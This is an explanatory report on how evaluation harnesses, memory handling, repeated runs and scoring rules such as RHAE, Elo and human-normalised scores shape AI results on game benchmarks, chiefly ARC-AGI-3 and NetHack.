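Space matters because the harness next adds a history of earlier turns, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. An ARC-AGI-3 board takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history soon gets too long to fit. The harness can then drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary (called compaction), or save everything to a file that the model can search. Dropping turns may remove the one that revealed a rule, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters 50 moves later. A complete file keeps every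 turn, but the model's search may miss the relevant one.

The model then reasons about its move, which current models usually do in private text before the reply. The harness determines whether that text is still in the model's input on the next turn. If it isn't, the input shows that the model moved left but not why.

Next, the harness has to find an action in the reply. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes a harness that accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. A click also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, which costs money but doesn't use up a move. BALROG's harness plays a default action instead, so a formatting mistake can waste a turn. When a model replies in ordinary text, it may discuss several actions before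 choosing one, and the harness may pick the wrong one.

Some harnesses accept several actions at once. Fox and colleagues allow up to 20 per turn in ARC-AGI-3. This saves a lot of text, but the model cannot react to an unexpected result partway through the sequence.

Finally, the harness stores something for the next turn, such as the reply, a note or a list of lessons. Some systems store much more. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model saves memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt while it plays.

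A harness can also take over part of the play. ARC Prize (2026) describes Reki, which won second place in a milestone contest for ARC-AGI-3. Reki shows recent boards as labelled images to Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model from Google, and asks for a description of what changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions. Roughly every ten steps, it updates a set of reflections. Reki also has fixed rules for exploratory clicks, which favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours, and it stops clicking on a type of object that never responds. A person wrote those rules, so Reki's score reflects human design as well as what Gemma can work out.

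### Switching the parts on and off

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with modules that an evaluator can turn on and off. It covers six well-known games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom story Ace Attorney. The perception module describes the state of the game in text. The memory module keeps recent turns and adds a written reflection on what went wrong. The 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* reports that 60% of runs without these modules beat random play, excluding models that cannot process images. With the modules, 86.7% of runs did.

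The researchers tested the modules separately on two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can ruin a level. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger numbers. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Sokoban: no modules | Memory | Perception | Both | 2048: no modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
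| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

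In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored several times higher when they received the positions of the boxes and walls as text. Their low scores without this text therefore came mostly from failing to read the screen, and a test that used only screenshots would have made them look like poor planners. The last three models scored zero even with accurate positions, so reading the screen was not their only problem.

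Memory brought the largest gains in 2048, and they went to the three weakest models. Without memory, these models had scored far below the 100.4 that random play scores. Zhang and colleagues explain that models that don't reason at length tend to repeat invalid moves. The memory module raised the three models to about the level of random play, seemingly by stopping them from getting stuck, so their gains are only weak evidence of better planning.

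The modules also gave some models help from OpenAI's o3, so those models' scores with the modules partly reflect o3's ability. The reflections in the memory module were written by o3, which meant GPT-4o with memory was getting advice from a stronger model. In Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, o3 also described what was on the screen.

Turning on the harness can change which model scores highest. In Candy Crush without the harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 177, and o3 scored 106, slightly below random play. With the harness, o3 came first with 647, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth with 416. The o3 scores come from single runs because of the cost, and scores in this game vary a lot, but the change is large. In Super Mario Bros., o3 got much further with the harness, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse.

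Hu and colleagues found that differently worded prompts for the same game, all carefully written, could give results more than a standard deviation apart. They searched automatically for the prompt that worked best on average across models, which reduced this variation by 34% to 64% in the game 2048.

### What the official ARC-AGI-3 harness left out

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a deliberately plain harness that had no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, that the last action in its reply would be carried out, and that the whole reply would be visible on the next turn. A model could therefore keep notes by including them in its reply, but the prompt only hinted at this.

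The original prompt only hinted that models could carry information forward, and OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models did not act on the hint. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they replied with only an action, while other models included their reasoning in their replies. In June, ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000.

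The early scores of GPT and Gemini models may therefore be too low, but the prompt cannot explain why every model did badly. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% at launch, and its successor Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with the new prompt. Scores from before and after April are also not quite comparable, because the human baseline and the maximum score for a level changed that month, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

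In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low performance to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That limit fits at most 42 full boards, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

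OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes, both ordinary settings in its developer API. The first kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The second used compaction, which gave the model a summary of its early moves instead of losing them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

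OpenAI reports only one score for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also set the limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters. It says this makes little difference because nearly all of the text is boards, in which each character is one token. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the test is easy to interpret because it compares the same model on the same games.

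The comparison with other companies' models was less sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in ARC Prize's tests. The two scores came from different harnesses and apparently from different games. ARC Prize lists the Opus 5 score alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which suggests that it comes from the semi-private set, while OpenAI used the public one.

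### The same model under two harnesses

ARC Prize responded by reporting two kinds of result, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness keeps the plain design, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's features to preserve private reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories.

Between March and September, the prompt in the plain harness changed from a hint about notes to a request for them, and ARC Prize added a second harness. The September post does not specify how much history the Standard harness keeps, so it is unclear whether the limit that OpenAI criticised still applied.

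For four models, scores are available under both conditions:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. The other three Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the higher score for each model but doesn't list the harness that produced it. The Provider Adapter label for Claude Fable 5.2 is an inference from the difference between the 97.72% that ARC Prize lists and the 81.2% that Faisal reports for the Standard harness.

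The ranking of the models depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with its provider's features. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. The Standard scores range over 31 points, but part of that spread may come from differences in how well the models take notes.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before each reply:

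| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49.8 | $23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38.2 | $21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48.1 | $19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40.7 | $18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37.3 | $18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26.1 | $17.3 |

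The 99.9% result comes from a run at high effort and the 62.7% result from a run at maximum effort, but the gap is almost as wide when both runs use maximum effort. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column may be chance.

In the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this. A model with no private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort thinks in private and loses that reasoning. Preserving reasoning is probably not the Provider Adapter's only advantage. With reasoning turned off, there was little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the score still rose from 35.2% in the Standard harness to 96.7% with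 the adapter, so the handling of long histories probably matters a lot.

Runs with the Provider Adapter, which let the model remember more, also took only a little over a quarter as long as runs with the other harness, across all levels of effort and both the public and semi-private games. In the 167 cases where both harnesses led to a solved game at the same level of effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

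Under either harness, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules and goals of hidden games. Its near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter show that it could do this, so the points it lost in the Standard harness reflect trouble remembering what it had learned. Good notes can make up for much of that. In one game, the model wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording on one turn that it was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

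Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. That comparison overstates the progress between the two models. But the article's title overstates the effect of the harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and most of that rise must be due to the model. Readers of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can easily make the same mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses, because a result there may come from either one, according to its notes.

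### Systems built for the games

Other developers have built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's memory. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on public games that the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search its history of moves. This raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

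The harness helped enormously with tr87, which was not one of the three games that the team had worked with, but not at all with another new game. These two results don't quite support the Foundation's conclusion that success with an engineered harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The tr87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could cope with boards in text form, so the format had not held it back there.

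The Duke team, Fox and colleagues, later developed the idea into PRO-LONG, a harness that saves every board, action and plan to a text file, which the model searches with code. The prompt is only about 30 lines long. The team also tested the same coding agent without the file. Averaged over three models, the file added 18 points on the 25 public games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%.

They then tested GPT-5.5 with fewer tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read the file, 27.2% when it could also search for patterns in the text, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. The tools for writing and editing files added another 2.9 points. A complete record was therefore of limited use until the model could analyse it with programs. In one game, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the rules, replayed all its past actions in it, and compared the predicted boards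 with the real ones.

The file also reduced how much context the model needed. When the context window was cut from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 with the file scored about the same (44.3%, within the margin of error), while the agent without the file got worse.

The file helped more in some games than in others. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks at once through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the file and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, such as sb26, it did well with or without the file.

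PRO-LONG also helped in NetHack, where a game can last thousands of moves and death is permanent. Fox and colleagues had models play the same dungeon five times in a row and kept the file from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.6's best attempt out of five averaged 24.5% on progression, a score for how far the player gets, compared with 13.5% without the file. On the first attempt, with no earlier game to consult, the advantage was modest. NetHack has little in common with ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, so a searchable record seems to be useful more generally.

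*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that requires the model to write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to search for a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Anthropic's models scored 98.98% with Schema.

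Zeng and colleagues ran each game once and reran any that scored below 80, keeping the better result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second run used more reasoning effort. For the Anthropic models, they switched from Opus 4.8 to the stronger Fable 5, so the 98.98% score combines results from two models. Keeping the best of several runs can raise a score considerably. Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on single runs but reached 60.1% with the best of five runs for each game.

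The number of actions allowed also affects the score. When Fox and colleagues limited both systems to 500 actions per game and took the better of two runs, Schema scored 84.4% and PRO-LONG 82.1%. With a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG scored 97.4% and cost about $1,750. Schema's best runs, which lasted up to 3,000 actions, cost at least $6,447.

NVIDIA (2026) reported a perfect score on the public games with AVO, a coding agent it first used to speed up programs for its graphics processors. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervising program steps in when progress stalls. Using Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels. NVIDIA says it changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation, not the underlying agent. It compares the result with a 30% baseline for Opus 5 alone, but that figure matches ARC Prize's official score, which apparently comes from the semi-private games, so the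 size of the improvement is uncertain.

All of these ARC-AGI-3 scores for PRO-LONG, Schema and AVO come from the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on those games just by replaying human moves, which shows how little a perfect public score can mean. PRO-LONG, Schema and AVO do much more than replay moves, but their scores cannot show how they would do on games their developers had never seen.

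It is also hard to estimate scores on hidden games from scores on public ones. The Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 says the public games are easier, and Opus 4.8 scored higher on them. But ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

There is some evidence that specialised systems can handle hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition by scoring 72.56% on the fully private set of games. Entrants had to run their systems offline, without access to the strongest commercial models.

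### What counts as the model

ARC Prize has two main arguments for a plain harness. The first is that every model should get the same conditions, so that differences in score reflect the models and not the skill of engineers who might supply a strategy. The second is that people can walk into the testing centre and finish these games without special software, and ARC Prize holds that a generally intelligent system should be able to do so too.

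OpenAI replies that no test measures a model on its own, since someone must always choose the settings. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both preserve. A harness that discards this reasoning therefore tests the model in conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its products.

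The comparison with people partly supports OpenAI. Human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Discarding a model's private reasoning after each move removes that memory. The Standard harness lets the model write its thoughts down, which is a fair test of whether it knows what to record, but people did not have to pass that test. The comparison also counts against treating PRO-LONG's results as equivalent to human play, as ARC Prize notes, because people could not write a maze-solving program during the game.

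Testing all models with identical settings may still be unfair to some. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, a seemingly neutral harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Using each provider's own features avoids this, but models whose providers have better software for managing memory will then score higher.

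Chollet proposed a compromise in response to OpenAI's experiment. He would exclude harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings if the provider offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He accepted that this could make comparisons between providers less equal, but thought that was tolerable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

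Chollet's rule clearly permits preserved reasoning and compaction and excludes Reki's rules about which shapes to click. PRO-LONG and AVO are harder to classify. PRO-LONG's searchable file contains no strategy for a particular game and also works in NetHack, but its developers designed it with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. AVO began as a tool for a different job and later gained an interface for these games. The rule depends on why someone built a feature, even though that reason doesn't change the feature's effect on the score.

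Outsiders also can't see everything that happens behind a provider's interface. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no tools, and keeps web search off in particular because a search could leak the hidden games. But it acknowledges that a provider might run its own tools before returning an answer. So even the Standard harness may be testing a model together with software the evaluator doesn't know about.

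The Foundation expects the boundary between model and harness to keep moving. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, a technique that outside researchers first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. If the same happens with searchable records, a future model could have something like PRO-LONG built in, and ARC Prize would count it as part of the model, though it now treats it as a separate harness.

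## How play is turned into a score

After a model has played a set of games, the evaluator has to reduce a record of thousands of actions to a number. Different scoring rules can give very different numbers for the same play. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had language models write 27 harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and tested each on 20 public games. The first versions finished 13.5% of the games and completed 34.5% of the levels on average. They scored 24.5% on RHAE, the official measure, which also depends on how many actions a model uses.

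### Wins and completion

The simplest score is the percentage of episodes that end in a win. It is easy to understand, and nobody has to decide how much a near miss is worth. But a player that dies in the first room scores the same as one that dies a step from the exit, so the percentage distinguishes players poorly when wins are rare. Paglieri and colleagues scored some of BALROG's games this way. On MiniHack, a set of short tasks based on NetHack, five of the twelve language models tied at 5%, including one with 1 billion parameters and one with 90 billion. The standard errors imply about 40 episodes per model, so a 5% score is two wins.

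In games with an opponent, the win rate also depends on the opponent's skill. The reasoning models that won about a third of their matches in gg-bench were playing opponents that its designers had chosen to be beatable.

Counting completed levels gives more detail than counting finished games, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. After the models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study had revised their harnesses twice, the share of runs that finished the game ft09 rose by 11 percentage points, but the average share of levels completed fell by 2.5 points, so other runs must have got stuck earlier than before.

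Some tests report both success and progress. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, GameWorld, which reports a success rate and average progress for 170 tasks in browser games. Progress on each task runs from 0 to 1 and records the furthest point the player reached, so a player that nearly wins and then loses keeps most of the credit.

### Progression in NetHack

In NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from deep in a dungeon and escape with it, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Almost no player wins, so a win rate would give nearly everyone zero. The game keeps a score, with points for things such as killing monsters and collecting gold, but people have won with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. A high score may only mean that the player collected a lot of gold.

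Paglieri and colleagues built a progression score from records of games that people had played. For each dungeon level $d$, they calculated the proportion of players who went on to win after reaching it, $p_D(d)$. They did the same for each experience level $x$, which measures how strong the character has become. A model's progression is the higher of the two values for the furthest levels it reached:

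$$P = 100 \times \max\big(p_D(d),\, p_X(x)\big)$$

The scale runs from 0% for the starting levels to 100% for a win. A human player who has reached 20% wins about one time in five, but the same score can greatly overstate a model's chances. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually picked up good equipment and experience on the way, whereas a model can run down the stairs without fighting and get the same credit shortly before something kills it. Using the higher of the two values favours this lopsided play.

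The scale also gives only a few points for the whole early game, because most people who reach the first few levels never win. The best single run in the original test reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, and no model averaged more than 1.6%. A model could get much better at surviving the early game without its progression changing much.

### Scores relative to a human player

Many games award points, and a point means something different in each game. In the comparison of sticky actions, DQN scored about 32 on Freeway and 4,687 on Beam Rider, so an average of its raw scores would mostly measure how well it plays Beam Rider. Atari researchers therefore usually convert each score to a human-normalised one. If the model scores $x$, a random player $r$ and a human player $h$, the result is:

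$$N = 100 \times \frac{x - r}{h - r}$$

Random play gets 0 and the human gets 100. The result depends on who the human was and how long they had practised.

An average of normalised scores can still mislead. In a game where the human does little better than random play, $h - r$ is small and a modest lead becomes a huge percentage. Suppose random play gets 10 points, the human 12 and the model 40. The model's normalised score is then 1,500%. If the model plays 49 other games at random, its mean over all 50 is still about 30%. The median over games avoids this problem but may not reflect failures. If a model got worse at just under half the games, and those were already its worst, its median would stay the same.

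AI GameStore uses a geometric mean instead. As Han and colleagues set out, each game's score $x_g$ is divided by the human median $m_g$, multiplied by 100, and kept between 1 and 10,000:

$$n_g = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{100\,x_g}{m_g},\; 1,\; 10^4\right), \qquad \text{Score} = \Big(\prod_{g=1}^{G} n_g\Big)^{1/G}$$

The geometric mean rewards all-round ability much more than brilliance at one game. A model that reaches half the human median on each of ten games gets 50 with either an ordinary or a geometric mean. A model that gets 10,000 on one game and 1 on the other nine has an ordinary mean of about 1,001 but a geometric mean of only 2.5.

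The lower limit of 1 prevents a single zero from making the whole score zero, but the choice of limit affects the result. If a model is at the limit on a third of the games, lowering the limit to 0.1 could cut its overall score by more than half. The models Ying and colleagues tested were at the limit on about a third of the games.

### Ratings from games between models

When models play against each other, evaluators can rank them without any human score. The usual method is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Player A's expected score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

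$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the game, A's rating changes according to how its actual score $S_A$ compares with the prediction:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant $K$ sets how much a single game can change a rating. Suppose A has a rating of 1,600, B has 1,400 and $K$ is 32. A's expected score is 0.76, so its rating rises by about 8 points if it wins and falls by about 24 if it loses. A draw lowers its rating by about 8 points, because it was expected to do better against a weaker player. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

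The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions. A group of models that all play terribly can have the same ratings as a group of grandmasters. Ratings from two tournaments are therefore comparable only if some players took part in both. Evaluators can provide this link by including an opponent of known strength, such as a chess engine with a rating from other competitions.

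Elo ratings also assume that one number can describe a player's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every pair is evenly matched. Short tournaments also add a lot of uncertainty. If a model wins ten games out of ten, its opponent could be far weaker or only about 180 points weaker, since a gap of that size would produce ten straight wins about one time in twenty.

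### Action efficiency

None of these scores measures how quickly a player learned the game. A count of completed levels, for example, leaves out how many actions StochasticGoose needed in the ARC-AGI-3 preview. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore scores action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a player needs with the number needed by people who are also seeing the game for the first time. An action is anything the player submits that affects the game, so reasoning and tool calls don't count.

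The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), starts with a score for each level. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model completes it in $a_l$, the level score is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^2\right)$$

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is an average in which each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If the model completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, there is also a cap equal to the weight of those levels as a share of the total:

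$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The total score is the mean of the game scores. Here is the calculation for a five-level game with a human baseline of 10 actions per level, in which the model clears three levels and then stops:

| Level and weight | Human actions | Model actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
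| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 10 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. The cap for three levels is 6/15, or 40%, so it has no effect here. The score is much lower than the 60% of levels the model completed, mostly because of the weighting and the penalty for extra actions. Without squaring, the score would be 18.3%.

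The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks would be too generous for a player that needs twice as many actions as a person. According to the changelog in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, the squaring and the level weights became part of the official scoring on 9 March 2026, the month of the launch.

The Foundation's paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text sets the limit at 115%, but its printed formula squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current description, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, confirms the 115% limit, and Han and colleagues give the same rule. A model reaches this limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

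Because of the bonus, a model can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. For example, a model that gets the full bonus on the first four levels of a five-level game can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. This differs slightly from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which explains 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

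RHAE gives the same top score to a player that matches the human baseline and to one that does far better. Han and colleagues' harness, VISTA, gives a model images of the game and lets it look back at any earlier frame. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games while using 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. Han and colleagues therefore also report total actions. A low total does not always mean efficient play, because a system that gives up early also uses few actions.

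RHAE also ignores how much computation went into each action. A model can try thousands of moves in a simulation it has written, and only the moves it plays in the game count towards its score. Instructions may also affect scores. According to OpenAI, models in the official test are not told how they will be scored, whereas VISTA's prompt includes an instruction to finish in as few actions as possible. A model told only to win has no reason to avoid a few extra moves to check an idea.

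### What "humans score 100%" means

When the Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. The figure is partly a result of selection, because the Foundation tested 414 candidate games and dropped or revised those that failed this standard. The final sets contain 135 games.

Typical players did much worse. In the data ARC Prize released in April 2026, players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on RHAE. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's settings, about four-fifths of that estimate.

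The 48% may understate what people can do at their best. The testers were members of the public who received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could spend up to 30 minutes on a game, but the typical failed attempt lasted only about six minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the limit. They might have done better with more patience or a larger reward. The Foundation did exclude sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

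The baseline in the RHAE formula sets a higher standard than this average because it leaves out people who got stuck. For each level, the Foundation ranks everyone who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Fewer people finish the later levels, and those who do are probably better players. On sp80, only two people completed the last level, so the one who took more actions sets the baseline for the level that counts most. Squaring magnifies any error from such a small sample. If a baseline is 20% more actions than it should be, a model's score for that level is 44% too high, unless the score reaches its limit.

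Until April, the second-best player set the baseline for each level. ARC Prize found that this made luck matter too much, because in at least one level players could rule out the shortest solution with an early choice, before they had any way to know better. It also found that someone could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. It switched the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

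momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the Foundation chose its measures to get a striking result. The two percentages do measure different things. One counts games that at least two people finished, and the other is an efficiency score on which the average tester would get about 48%. But the gap was real, because the best model at launch scored 0.5%, and no reasonable choice of human average would have closed it.

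momom2 also argues that RHAE comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best human. The objection is right that the score hides superhuman play, but it exaggerates the penalty below that level. The baseline is a median player, and a model that needs 20% more actions still gets 69% of the credit for a level. At twice the actions it gets 25%.

### Variation between runs

A model can score differently each time it plays the same games. To measure this, Lehmann and Vahdati ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on 20 public games with the same harness. Its scores ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%, with a mean of 48.5% and a standard deviation of 4.0 points. In their main study they had run it only once, and it scored 53.6%, five points above that mean. Scores on single games varied far more, typically with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

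ARC Prize runs each model only once, so its results don't show how much a model's score varies between runs. If the 55 semi-private games vary as much as the public ones did, the standard deviation of a total score would be about 2.4 points. Two equally good models would then differ by about 7 points or more in one comparison out of twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness is only slightly larger. These estimates are rough because they come from one harness that the researchers picked after seeing its results, and because scores near 100% have less room to vary.

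### Cut-offs

The Foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. It argues that this hardly affects the score, because finishing the level after that point would earn less than 4%. That is true for that level, but the model also can't play the later levels, which count for more.

Suppose a model playing the five-level game from the earlier example would need 60 actions to finish level 2 because it is slow to discover a rule. It would then understand the game and could match the human baseline on the remaining levels, for a score of 87%. The cut-off ends play after 50 actions on level 2, so the model scores 6.7% instead.

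Few games will be this extreme. Han and colleagues tested the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol by replacing the official limits, which include 12 hours of running time, with 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game. The score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. They changed both limits together, so their separate effects are unknown. The 4.4-point gain could also be chance, because Lehmann and Vahdati's repeated runs of a single harness differed from each other by 4.7 points on average.

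### Cost

GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost ARC Prize about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they finished. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it lists cost more than $17,000.

A low cost can also be a sign of worse play. In one case from Lehmann and Vahdati's study, a model's revisions to its harness cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44% to 22%. Cost is the main obstacle to measuring properly how much scores vary between runs. The harness that Lehmann and Vahdati ran ten times cost about $8 per game, while ten Standard runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost around $260,000.

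## How models play games they have read about

Language models have usually read about a famous game before they play it, so testing them on one shows whether they can apply what they have read. An early example, BALROG (Paglieri et al., 2024), tested language models on six games without training them on the games or showing them examples of play. The models did fairly well at simple tasks but made almost no progress in NetHack. Newer models have since beaten many of these results, and later experiments help to explain them.

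### Six games in 2024

The six games ranged from errands that take a person seconds to a dungeon that takes years to master. The scores below are the best averages with text descriptions only:

| Game | What the player does | Actions needed | Time for a person to master | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows a short instruction in a grid of rooms | About 10 | Seconds | 77.6% (GPT-4o) |
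| TextWorld | Searches a house or cooks a recipe, in text only | About 100 | Minutes | 42.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing the words that form the rules | About 100 | Hours | 43.9% (Llama 3.2 90B) |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and stays alive | About 1,000 | Hours | 33.1% (GPT-4o) |
| MiniHack | Completes short tasks based on NetHack | About 100 | Hours | 15.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
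| NetHack | Fetches an amulet from deep in a dungeon | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years | 1.6% (o1-preview) |

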